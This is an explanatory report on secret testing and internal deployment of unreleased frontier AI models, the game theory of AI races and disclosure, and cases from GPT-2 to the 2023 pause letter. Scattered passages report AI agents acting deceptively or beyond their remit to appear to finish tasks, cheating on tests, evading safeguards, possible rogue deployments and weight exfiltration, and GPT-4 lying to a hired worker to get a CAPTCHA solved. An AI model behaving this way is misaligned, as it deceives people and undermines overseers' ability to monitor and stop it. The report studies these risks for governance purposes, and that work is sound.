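# Secret testing of unreleased AI models and the race between developers

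## What counts as secret testing, and who can see it

Companies that build advanced AI models test them, and usually use them internally, before anyone outside has access. According to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*, a legal commentary (Pistillo, 2025; current version May 2026), OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. "Secret testing" loosely refers to this testing and internal use when outsiders don't know what the model can do, or don't know that it exists. It matters most at the frontier developers, the few companies that train models at or near the highest capability yet reached. These companies compete with one another, and one that discloses information about a model early also gives that information to its rivals.

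An unreleased model is a trained or partly trained model that the public cannot use. Pre-deployment testing means the safety and capability tests that a company, or someone it invites, runs before releasing a model. Internal deployment means using a model for real work inside the company that built it, whether or not outsiders can also use it. The internal-public gap is the difference between the best model inside a company and the best one it offers the public, measured in months or capability.

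### From training run to release

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI launched in September 2026, is a convenient example because OpenAI described several of the steps. Examples from other companies' models cover the rest.

During training, engineers save working copies of the unfinished model, called checkpoints, as files that a thief could copy. In its safety overview for Astra, OpenAI lists encrypting checkpoints and stricter isolation among the measures it took to protect the model during development. At this stage, the people who know about a model are mostly those who train it and those who gave them the computing power. Rivals would also like to know, and *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) counts early news of a training run as sensitive business information that a careless disclosure rule could leak.

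Tests begin on the checkpoints. Staff measure what the model can do, look for dangerous abilities, and check for misalignment, meaning the pursuit of goals its developers did not intend. OpenAI made one such check a "blocking" alignment evaluation, required before internal use. Anthropic set aside 24 hours to stress-test Claude Mythos Preview before its staff used it widely, a short time for a model that people would then rely on every day.

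Some outsiders may learn of an unreleased model by invitation. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR, a nonprofit that measures the abilities and risks of AI agents, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release. Government testers sometimes get access too. Charnock and colleagues describe how Anthropic and OpenAI gave British and American government institutes non-public versions of their safety filters so the institutes could try to break them.

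Employees start using a model before it is finished. Anthropic wrote that it gave employees several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 late in training for provisional use, and that use broadened over time. Testing therefore overlaps with work, and the model keeps changing while people use it. By then it is not much of a secret inside the company, but outsiders see almost no sign of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that a product on the market produces public signals, such as user complaints, researchers' analyses and press coverage, while a model used only inside a company produces none. Regulators cannot independently find out which internal systems exist, so they depend on what companies report, even where a law such as California's SB 53 requires summaries of the risk from internal use.

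Business partners are next to get access. On launch day, OpenAI quoted the makers of Devin, a coding agent, on how well Astra had done on their internal benchmark, so they must have had the model earlier. The public heard about Astra's risk rating that same week. SiliconANGLE, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI disclosed on the Tuesday that Astra had reached the "critical" level of risk in the company's safety framework. That rating concerns hacking. Axios explained in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) that a model at this level can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems. A limited set of organisations got access on the Thursday, and paying customers were to follow within days.

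Google did the same at the end of the month. In *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu (2026) announced a model that was "rolling out soon". Google gave trusted cyber defenders access first and gave no date for a general launch, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *Google Begins Phased Rollout Of Gemini 4 Argon, Starting With Cyber Defenders*. For a while in such a rollout, hardly anyone can check the company's claims about a model that everyone knows exists.

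Even after a model's general release, not everyone has access to the same version. Anthropic released one model in two forms: Claude Fable 5, for general use, with safeguards that block high-risk work in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5, for a small number of trusted partners, with the relevant safeguards lifted. Employees may use yet another version. Kwon and Casper note that frontier developers often use "helpful-only" versions internally, which comply with any request, and that an internal system may have permission to change experimental code or launch training runs. Customers who study the public version learn only part of what the internal one can do.

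### A disputed term

Researchers do not agree on what internal deployment covers. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define it as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". Kwon and Casper use nearly the same words, and Meta's safety framework has a similar definition. On a strict reading, the quoted definition stops applying to a model on the day it goes on sale, even if staff keep using it as before.

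Charnock and colleagues reject the definition for that reason. They count a model as internally deployed if it performs "privileged tasks" inside the company. These are tasks that shape the company's AI research, development or core infrastructure, such as generating training data or doing safety research. Selling the model to customers as well does not change how much freedom it has inside the company or who monitors it there. For models that only the developer can use, they prefer the term "unreleased".

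This seems the better division, though it handles some cases oddly. Pistillo uses "internal deployment" as an umbrella term that includes use by a company's legal or personnel department. An assistant that only the personnel department can use therefore counts under the exclusive definition but probably not under the "privileged tasks" one. The reverse is true of a coding model that is also on sale. Charnock and colleagues concede that exclusivity brings its own danger, because outsiders can't estimate what a thief could do with a model that none of them have used.

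### What a company can keep to itself

A company can keep secret that a model exists, what it can do, what staff use it for, or what went wrong in tests.

Outsiders first need to know that a model exists, because they cannot ask about one they have never heard of. Knowing what it can do can also help protect people. METR gives the example of an image generator without the usual restrictions that can produce photorealistic pictures of any scene. People who don't know such a generator exists are easier to fool because they have less reason to distrust the pictures they see. One of the four disclosures Charnock and colleagues want most is a broad account of how internal models differ in capability from public ones.

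How a model is used is harder to guess from outside. The same model might draft marketing copy or rewrite its successor's training code, and a benchmark score doesn't show which. Charnock and colleagues would have companies report the kinds of task, how long a model runs without a human steering it, and what share of changes to the training pipeline a human expert reviews. Companies already volunteer some of this information. OpenAI has said that its researchers used Codex, its coding system, to monitor and debug the training run for Codex releases.

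Companies have most reason to be embarrassed about failures, such as a model cheating on a test, getting round a safeguard or covering its tracks. METR assessed the best internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, and found that agents facing hard tasks routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions to finish them, or to appear to finish them. Some of its evidence came from incidents the companies had reported to it privately. Requiring companies to publish every such incident could backfire by giving them a reason to look less closely. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest confidential review by third parties to avoid it.

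### Confidentiality, concealment and anonymous tests

Most silence before a release is ordinary confidentiality. Companies do not discuss unfinished products, and they withhold details that would help someone steal or copy them. METR accepts this and compares disclosing a model's capabilities to disclosing a newly found software flaw, which a responsible finder does not announce publicly right away. It also grants that hiding a model's existence gives some protection against theft.

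Deliberate concealment means choosing to keep a particular fact from people who would act on it: a regulator entitled to ask, an evaluator whose verdict the company will cite, or the people who bear the risk. From outside, it looks like ordinary confidentiality. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) discloses terms that illustrate the problem. Participating companies could withdraw silently until they had approved the use of their non-public information, and they could redact that information. METR flagged redactions only where it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions. It stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had held back nothing important to those conclusions. There is no evidence that any of them abused the terms, but readers could not tell from the report whether a fifth company had joined and then withdrawn.

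In anonymous public testing, anyone can use the model, but the company hides its name. The practice was already established in 2024, when LMSYS, the research group behind a popular site for comparing chatbots, published a policy that Willison (2024) quoted on his blog. The policy let developers offer the group's users a model under a false name as long as its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) were not open and no public service offered it.

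In 2026 developers usually ran secret tests on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. A model called Pony Alpha appeared there in February, and five days later the Chinese company Zhipu confirmed that it was part of its GLM-5 system, according to a Reuters story on LexisNexis. Hunter Alpha followed on 11 March. Many people thought it was DeepSeek's next model until Xiaomi called it an "early internal test build" of its own, as The Standard reported in *Mystery AI model suspected to be DeepSeek V4* (2026). By then it had processed more than 160 billion tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The Chinese technology outlet 极客公园 (GeekPark), in *有头有脸的大模型公司，集体搞起“匿名公测”* (2026), adds that OpenAI, xAI and NVIDIA have run similar tests. Testing anonymously gives developers opinions that aren't influenced by their name, and the mystery is also good advertising.

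Users get a free model but face some uncertainty about their data. The notice on Hunter Alpha said that its provider logged all prompts and might use them to improve the model. OpenRouter's *Ox Alpha* (2026) states that the provider of that later model, who "has chosen to remain anonymous", keeps prompts but does not train on them. Amateurs tried to identify this provider by comparing error messages and the way the model splits up text. According to SiliconANGLE, one of them warned that such matches show shared infrastructure but do not prove identity. Anonymous testing thus lets anyone, including rivals, inspect a model's capability fairly openly, but the public cannot tell who is responsible for the model.

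### Why a model can do harm before release

Secret testing matters beyond business if unreleased models can hurt people. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment*, from January 2025, argues most directly that they can, and criticizes safety policies that concentrate on testing a model just before its public release.

Theft is the first of METR's three dangers. Someone can steal a model's weights before its release, and testing how the model behaves towards customers does not prevent this. METR adds that a company can withdraw a model from sale or tell its employees to stop using it, which ends the associated risk. But it cannot untrain the model, so the risk of theft remains as long as the weights exist and security is weak.

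Another danger is that employees could use a powerful model for their own ideological or practical ends. METR doubts that society wants a few individuals deciding in secret how to use such a model. The reduced safeguards that Kwon and Casper describe make this kind of misuse easier. The model itself may also act in ways that nobody intended. METR imagines an agent that sabotages research, copies its weights off the company's hardware, or persuades or coerces people. This could happen during training, before anyone has scheduled a pre-release test.

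The 2025 essay gives no case of any of this, but there is now some evidence about unintended action. METR's 2026 assessment concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have made one highly robust against the company's efforts to find it and shut it down. This danger is more limited than the one the essay described, though METR expected it to grow within months.

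Ordinary product safety rules, such as crash tests for cars and choking-hazard checks for toys, assume that the buyer is the person at risk and is safe until the sale. Kwon and Casper find the same assumptions in AI regulation: development comes before deployment, the risk comes from outside use, and duties begin when a product enters the market. METR says this approach would be right if most of the danger from AI came from malicious customers or mass adoption. The disagreement is about whether most of the danger does come from those sources. Anyone who thinks that possessing a model, or using it in-house, can endanger strangers has to look for other precedents, and METR looks to dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where strict security applies long before deployment.

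Product law can apply during development when development itself puts people at risk. Kwon and Casper note, for example, that drug companies must give the American regulator their trial protocols and results before and during testing, well before a medicine is sold.

METR says pre-release tests are probably necessary, but it wants companies to test for dangerous capabilities earlier, at the latest before widespread internal use. It also asks them to secure model weights before building anything stronger, monitor what models do in-house, publish their policies on these matters, and give whistleblowers stronger protection. The checks that Anthropic and OpenAI ran before staff use in 2026 partly meet the request for earlier testing, but both companies disclosed them only after their own staff had carried them out.

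## Before the race: what formal models predict about secrecy and safety

A developer that keeps an unreleased model secret leaves its rivals unsure how far ahead it is. It is hard to tell by intuition alone whether this uncertainty makes the race safer, because a rival might relax or might assume the worst and cut corners on safety to catch up. Game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what other people choose, offers a way to work it out. In *Racing to the precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) used it and concluded that the more the racing teams know about capabilities, including their own, the greater the danger, a result they called surprising.

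### The model and a worked example

In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and a maximum µ. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

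A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. If a rival succeeds, the team gets 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Dropping every precaution adds only 1 to a team's score, so when µ is large, skill decides most races and a team gains little by being reckless.

Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team can do better by changing only its own choice. They do this for teams that know nobody's capability, including their own (no information), teams that know only their own (private information), and teams that know everyone's (public information).

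With no information, µ = 1 and e = 1, two teams are in the same position, so both choose the same safety level s and each wins half the time. If one team reduces its precautions by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε. A win is worth s, so it gains εs. But in the half of cases that it would have won anyway, its AI is now more likely to fail, which lowers its expected payoff by ε/2. The gain and loss are equal at s = 1/2, so the winner has a 50% chance of causing a disaster.

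With public information, each team sees both capabilities. At e = 1 the weaker team gets nothing from the stronger team's success, so it will drop every precaution for any chance of winning, which can raise its score to its full capability. The stronger team stays in front only if its precautions are no larger than its lead in capability, so it sets s equal to that lead. The lead averages 1/3, the average gap between two random numbers from 0 to 1, so the winner's AI fails about 67% of the time, up from 50%.

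### Which information does the damage

This apparent argument for secrecy omits the case closest to secret testing, which is private information. A company that tests an unreleased model learns how strong the model is, while its rivals do not.

In the example, a team with private information and capability x sets s = x/2. To see why, suppose its rival follows this rule and the team aims for the score that a team of capability z would get under it. It wins with probability z and can keep a safety level of x − z/2. The product, z(x − z/2), is largest when z = x, so the team does best by following the rule too. The stronger team wins, its capability averages 2/3, its safety level averages 1/3, and the risk is again 67%.

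The whole rise from 50% to 67% comes from teams learning their own strength, because a team that knows it is weak also knows it can win only by taking risks. Learning the rival's strength adds nothing to the rise in this example, so keeping that secret would not make anyone safer.

Armstrong and colleagues defend the no-information case in a footnote. AI groups know what resources they have, they argue, but not how hard AI is to build, so they are effectively ignorant of their own capability. That was a fair description in 2013. It fits companies that test their checkpoints throughout training much less well, and for them the useful comparison is between private and public information. The paper's formulas give these risks of disaster for two teams:

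| Setting | No information | Private information | Public information |
|---|---|---|---|
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Knowing the rival's capability makes the race more dangerous when skill matters more (µ = 2) and safer when the teams mind losing less (e = 0.5). Armstrong and colleagues write that private information is safer than public information at maximal enmity, but by their own formulas this is true only when µ is above 1. At or below 1, the two are equally safe.

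The pattern depends on who takes risks. When information is private, only weak teams gamble, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too, which quickly becomes rare as µ grows. When information is public, the leader gambles whenever the runner-up is close, which stays fairly common however strong both teams are.

More competitors usually raise the risk. With five teams at µ = 1 and e = 1, it is 80% with no information and 83% at either of the other two information levels. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favour mergers between teams. Their advice on secrecy is more qualified than its heading, "the curse of too much information". They recommend that teams share what they know when capability and enmity are low and keep it secret when either is high, and they warn that secrecy can hinder the trust any agreement needs. People still often defend secrecy by arguing that openness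 spurs rivals on, though Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, changed his mind about openness in 2025.

### Luck, close rivals and distant ones

In the 2013 model the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let luck into the race. They write about states competing for a dangerous military technology, but the structure is the same. If k is a competitor's capability minus its safety level, then competitor 1 beats competitor 2 with probability

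exp(mk₁) / (exp(mk₁) + exp(mk₂)).

The "decisiveness" of the race is m. At m = 0, the result is a coin toss. A lead of 0.2 wins 73% of the time at m = 5 and 88% at m = 10. As m grows, the model approaches the model of Armstrong and colleagues.

Races are generally safer when decisiveness, m, is low, because luck matters more and cutting corners gains a competitor less. The effect of sharing information also depends on m. Competitors who can see each other's progress may find that they are far apart, in which case they have little reason to race and can both be careful. Or they may find that they are nearly level and abandon precautions. Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public information is riskier than private only when decisiveness is high. In the case they plot, with µ = 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, the switch comes at m = 6. But openness adds almost no risk in that case when m is unlimited,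 where the older formulas give a risk of about 49% whether information is public or private.

This makes it important to know how decisive a real race is. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect m to be low when researchers are still looking for an idea that works and high when they are improving an existing technology by known steps. Their example is the atomic bomb. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed ran from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the American and British governments knew much more clearly what a bomb would require, and the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test despite Edward Teller's fear that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere. By this standard, the frontier AI race in 2026 is probably fairly decisive, since developers are improving on models they already know how to build.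 Nobody has measured m for it, though, and an unexpected research result could lower it again.

The historical cases that Emery-Xu and colleagues offer are less convincing than the mathematics. In their account of the missile race, Soviet leaders boasted of missiles they did not have, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, so the United States raced to catch up. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had 4 intercontinental missiles to its own 40. They suggest that credible disclosure might have prevented the race. But after learning this, the United States went on to build more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, which the model does not explain. The missile race also involved stockpiling a known weapon, which they distinguish from the kind of race they study.

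Sputnik fits better, because its public launch in 1957 showed the Americans that a rival was just ahead, and President Eisenhower, who had given speed a low priority, changed course. The opposite case is South Africa, which assembled its first nuclear weapon in secret in 1979 and five more by 1990 without provoking a race. Emery-Xu and colleagues class South Africa as close to a capable leader, which seems doubtful because it had only six bombs and the world had two nuclear superpowers.

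*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants in a simplified race chose the unsafe option more often when they were behind, and that they also responded to their opponent's last move. Attitudes to risk alone did not explain the choices. A game played by volunteers is very different from the decisions of a company's board, but the result agrees with the idea that believing oneself behind is dangerous in itself. States may be more patient. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models states that can deploy a technology before they know how to make it safe. In that model, a state that is behind and either weak or only moderately hostile holds back unless it catches up with the leader.

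### Why a firm might disclose anyway

All of the calculations above fix in advance who knows what. Emery-Xu and colleagues list this among their model's limits, because real competitors choose what to reveal. Economists have studied that choice in ordinary markets since at least 1981, when Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each explained why a seller might volunteer information that no law requires. Grossman did so in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, and Milgrom reviewed the subject in *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (2008).

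Suppose buyers know that a product's quality lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and that sellers can prove the true figure at no cost. If all sellers keep quiet, buyers will pay for a quality of 50. A seller at 80 does better by proving it, and so does everyone else above 50. Once those sellers have done so, buyers can work out that the remaining ones average 25. Now everyone above 25 has a reason to prove their quality, and so on down the scale until only the very worst seller gains nothing by it. Economists call this unravelling. Buyers come to treat silence as a sign of low quality, so good sellers disclose.

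Companies do keep secrets, however, and in 1983 Robert Verrecchia reconciled the theory with that fact by giving disclosure a cost. Zhu points out in the lecture slides *Verrecchia (1983)* that when the cost is zero, Verrecchia's result is the same as Grossman's. In the example, a cost of 20 stops the process at 40. Sellers below 40 stay silent, and buyers value what those sellers offer at 20. A seller at exactly 40 gets 20 whether it discloses or not. If the cost is 50 or more, nobody discloses.

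For an AI developer, the most likely drawback of disclosure is copying. Proof that an unreleased model can do something new attracts investors, staff and customers, but it also shows rivals that the thing is possible and perhaps how to do it. The harm from copying probably grows with the achievement, since the best results are the ones most worth copying. Suppose copying removes 60% of the value of whatever a developer reveals. The strongest developer, at 100, would keep 40 by disclosing, while silence is worth 50 to it, so it stays silent and so does everyone else. Silence is then no longer a sign of a weak model. It may even hide the best model in the field, leaving rivals to guess, as the US Air Force had to in the 1950s.

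Zhu adds that the cost of disclosure can fall over time, which lowers the threshold for disclosing. This fits companies that say little about a model before launch and a great deal on launch day, when most of its abilities are exposed to rivals anyway. Her other explanation for delay is that a manager may withhold bad news in the hope that good news will arrive to offset it. A developer that finds a model cheating in tests has a similar reason to wait until it has fixed the problem, then announce the problem and the fix together.

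Unravelling also needs an audience that knows the model exists and has something the company wants. Buyers can refuse to pay, but a stranger who might be hurt by a stolen or runaway model has nothing the company wants. Market pressure can therefore lead companies to reveal a good deal about a model's value to customers, but much less about the danger it poses to everyone else.

### Changing the assumptions

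The 2013 model has a single winner, and only the winner's precautions count. This suits a race in which the danger comes from the finished product, but it fits internal testing poorly, because a model can do harm inside the company that finishes second. Emery-Xu and colleagues cover this case with an extension in which the loser's safety level also counts. Each competitor's precautions still slow it down as much as before but now protect it less, since its safety depends partly on the other side, so both take fewer precautions. In the two-team example with no information, giving winner and loser equal weight cuts each team's safety level from 1/2 to 1/4 and raises the risk from 50% to 75%.

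Real accidents also don't harm everyone equally. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that Armstrong and colleagues assume they do, by giving every firm a payoff of 0 in a disaster. A company that expected to survive an accident that ruined others would take more risks than the model predicts.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety as they try to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). When the same total resources are spread over more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe if they achieve it. Above a certain number of firms, they race even though the expected value of success is negative. This supports the older model's case for fewer teams, but fewer firms also means less price competition and more power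 for those that remain.

Armstrong and colleagues also leave out binding rules. If capabilities were public in their example and an enforced law required s to be at least 1/2, the weaker team could no longer drop all its precautions. The stronger team could then set s at 1/2 plus its lead, up to the maximum of 1. Its safety level would average 0.79, and the risk would fall from 67% to 21%. But enforcing the law requires measuring s, which is hard when a company tests in secret.

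Competitors may also restrain one another without a regulator, an aim shared by later proposals for coordinated pausing. To do this, they need to know what their rivals are doing as well as how strong they are. Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms in *Racing to Ruin* that earn profits while they advance a technology, until both stop or a disaster ends the profits of both. When the risk is high enough, each would stop if the other did. If each sees immediately that the other has stopped, both stop by a definite point. If each learns of the other's stopping only after a long enough delay, they can end up racing forever, which makes disaster certain. In one numerical example, though, the average delay would have to be more than fifteen times the average wait for a disaster. On those numbers, secrecy alone would not keep two firms racing forever if they trusted each other to be rational.

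Distrust makes things worse, and faster news does not always help. Suppose each firm thinks there is only an 8% chance that its rival is rational, and otherwise expects it never to stop. When news is slow, two rational firms can still stop at the same moment, because waiting for proof that the other has stopped would take too long. When news is faster, both are tempted to wait for that proof, so the race goes on until disaster. A firm does better to stop first and rely on its rival to notice only when news is faster still. In Fudenberg and Koh's example, both firms wait if the average news delay is between about 0.6 and 2.3 times the average wait for a disaster. A small increase in transparency could therefore do harm in that example, although a large one would help.

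Fudenberg and Koh's later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), deals directly with hidden internal models. Two firms choose how fast to develop while knowledge of safety advances at a fixed fraction g of top speed. If the best deployed model gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms face a growing risk of disaster. They can tacitly agree to keep pace with safety knowledge, each threatening to race if the other does. But each firm sees only the models the other has deployed, some time after they were developed. A firm that secretly develops at top speed therefore gains a lead equal to this delay multiplied by 1 − g before its rival finds out. If safety knowledge advances at half of top speed and models stay hidden for six months, the lead is worth three months of full-speed work.

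If racing carries little risk, the firms race however long the delay is, and if the risk is high, they can hold back regardless. At intermediate risk, they can keep holding back only if the delay is short enough, which gives the firms themselves a reason to let someone reveal their internal progress. Fudenberg and Koh mention that an embedded evaluator could do this. These results assume that both firms know how large the risk is and where safe development ends, but real developers disagree about both.

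None of these models distinguishes revealing capabilities from revealing safeguards, though the two can have opposite effects. In the 2013 model, "information" means only knowledge of capability. Suppose one team discovers a precaution that slows development half as much as existing ones and shares it with the other team. Each team's score becomes c − s/2, which has the same effect as doubling µ. In the two-team example, the risk then falls from 67% to 42% with public information and to 33% with private information. The teams can share the safeguard without revealing how capable their models are.

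*The IAEA Solution* describes another option, a pact in which the laggard gives up a risky technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Such a pact can sometimes hold without outside enforcement, because each side would lose by breaking it.

In practice, information about a safeguard can also reveal a capability. Rivals who learn that a developer built a filter to stop its model from helping with a particular kind of cyberattack may infer that the model can carry one out. The developer could still publish how the filter works and how often it fails in tests, while leaving out what the model does without it, and most of the safety benefit in the example would remain.

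## 2019 to 2024: staged release, reporting rules and the first pause proposals

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but released only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million parameters compared with 1.5 billion in the largest. OpenAI feared people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in email or mass-produce abusive posts. It released the 355-million-parameter version in May, the 774-million-parameter version in August and the full model in November. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* that releasing the model in stages gave OpenAI time to study the risks as the models grew, and gave everyone else time to adapt.

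OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model but publicly described what it could do and explained the decision. In May 2019 the company published sample outputs from all four versions of the model so that others could build detectors, and it gave four outside research groups access under a legal agreement. It also monitored forums where people discussed misuse. It found some discussion, which it attributed to press coverage of its own announcement, and a small number of explicit plans, but no direct misuse. It acknowledged that this kind of monitoring could miss a skilled criminal group or a government.

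The delay could not last, because others could rebuild the model from its published description. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, planned to publish his own copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. A group at Brown University did publish a similar model. Solaiman and colleagues concluded that secrecy could no longer protect anyone once OpenAI had described the model and released the smaller versions.

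Several other developers tried cautious releases, with mixed results. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only on a hosted service in 2022, but the weights leaked 12 days later, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) had already proposed that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets early access, because an auditor who publishes unflattering results may lose access next time if the developer chooses. The closest equivalent to such a board came in June 2026, when a presidential order published in the Federal Register proposed a voluntary arrangement in which developers and the US government would choose early users together.

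### GPT-4 and the test in India

OpenAI handled GPT-4 differently, finishing training in August 2022 but not announcing the model until 14 March 2023. In between, it launched ChatGPT with an older model, GPT-3.5, which millions of people took to be the state of the art even though OpenAI already had a better model. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) puts GPT-4 around the top tenth of test takers on a simulated bar exam and GPT-3.5 around the bottom tenth. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's size, training method and computing power from the report, citing both safety and "the competitive landscape".

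According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, more than 50 outside experts, in fields from chemistry to law, tested early versions of the model in the months before it was announced. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose testing team later became METR, tested whether the model could copy itself and gather resources without help. ARC found that it could not, though in one exercise the model persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have a vision impairment. ARC could not train the model further for these tasks and never had access to the final version, which OpenAI said had improved in some relevant abilities.

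OpenAI wrote that it spent six months on this work partly because it worried that a race between developers could lower safety standards and speed up the whole field. It hired forecasters to estimate how the launch would affect rivals. They predicted that either waiting another six months or launching more quietly would reduce the acceleration. Their forecast supports the argument that openness speeds up rivals. OpenAI added that a quiet launch helps little when anyone can try the new abilities. It did not report whether the forecasts changed its launch date.

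Some people used GPT-4 before its launch in March without knowing it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, confirmed after the launch that its Bing search chatbot had been running on GPT-4 for five weeks (Fortune, 2023). An earlier test became much more controversial.

Microsoft and OpenAI had set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before their first release. Microsoft says the board's review processes began in 2021 and that GPT-4 went through them. But in June 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, told The New York Times he had heard that Microsoft had quietly tested a new version of Bing in India in 2022 without the board's approval, and that some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4. He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was behaving strangely, and did nothing to stop a wider rollout. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman,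 replied that the tests in India had not used any OpenAI models.

Microsoft's chatbot Sydney had problems in India before its public launch. Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney* found complaints on a Microsoft forum from before the launch, including one from a user whom the chatbot had called "irrelevant and doomed". The customer service agent who answered another complaint did not seem to know what product the user meant. Microsoft said at the time only that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020.

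Microsoft's denial lasted until 2026. In April of that year, The New Yorker reported that the test had used GPT-4 and that OpenAI had advised against it. Microsoft then confirmed the use of GPT-4, according to Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims* (2026). In court the following month, Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, also described a deployment in India before the board's review. She did not think the model had posed a huge risk, but she wanted the companies to set strong precedents before the technology grew more powerful, according to *Elon Musk's lawsuit is putting OpenAI's safety record under the microscope*. Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, never told the company's own board of directors about the test, according to a book by the journalist Keach Hagey that is summarised in *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*.

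This went beyond ordinary confidentiality, because a review board cannot assess a model before release if nobody tells it the release is coming, and the users in India could not judge a risk they had not heard of. It is less clear who meant to hide what, since Shaw may have repeated what colleagues told him and accounts differ on how much OpenAI's leaders knew when the test began.

Later models did not always get as much testing as GPT-4. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o's safety before its launch in May 2024, according to people who spoke to Fortune (2024).

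### The letter asking for six months

On 22 March 2023, eight days after GPT-4's launch, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter titled *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted a pause that outsiders could verify, and they wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly.

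More than 1,100 people had signed by the time Fortune (2023) reported on the letter a week later. They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque, who ran Stability AI. Connor Leahy, the student who had decided against publishing his copy of GPT-2, signed as head of the AI company Conjecture. The Future of Life Institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures.

No leading developer agreed to the pause. Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not do so for some time, but this was a statement of plans rather than a promise, and outsiders had no way to check it. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, in July. Max Tegmark, who had organised the letter, told The Guardian (2023) in September that he had never expected it to stop the companies. He said executives were locked in a "race to the bottom", which is roughly what the race models of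 the previous decade predict for close rivals who mind losing.

The signatories proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the six months to write shared safety rules, which outsiders would audit. Critics were therefore a little unfair to object that nobody had said how the time would be used. But the signatories did not say which laboratories or experts would write the rules, which dangers the rules had to cover or what would happen if the work was unfinished in September. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the letter, admitted in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* that solving the problems would take longer than six months, and defended the pause as a way to build political will.

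They also pointed to a precedent from biology. In the 1970s scientists halted some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because of possible hazards. The scientists met at Asilomar in California in 1975 and ended the halt by agreeing on containment rules that laboratories could apply, matched to the danger of each kind of experiment. The AI developers in 2023 had no draft of such rules and were competing for a much larger market.

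Secrecy made the proposed six-month pause even harder to carry out. OpenAI had not published how much computing power it used to train GPT-4, so another developer could not easily tell whether its next model would be "more powerful than GPT-4". The organisers argued that six months was too short for others to catch up. That depended on how far behind the others were, which companies with unreleased models had not disclosed.

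The letter may have had more effect on public debate. In May the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Time reported that the statement was meant to make such concerns easier to voice, and that some critics of the March letter thought talk of apocalypse distracted people from harms AI companies were already causing. The Future of Life Institute later dropped the six-month limit. In 2025 it called for a ban on superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until there was scientific agreement that it could be made safely and the public supported it (CyberScoop, *Open letter calls for prohibition on superintelligent AI, highlighting growing mainstream concern*).

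### Coordinated pausing

A pause that starts on a fixed date stops everyone, whether or not anyone has found a danger. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, of the Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed a more selective plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023), in which test results decide when to stop. It has five steps:

1. Developers, or outside assessors, test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
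2. If a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and development work.
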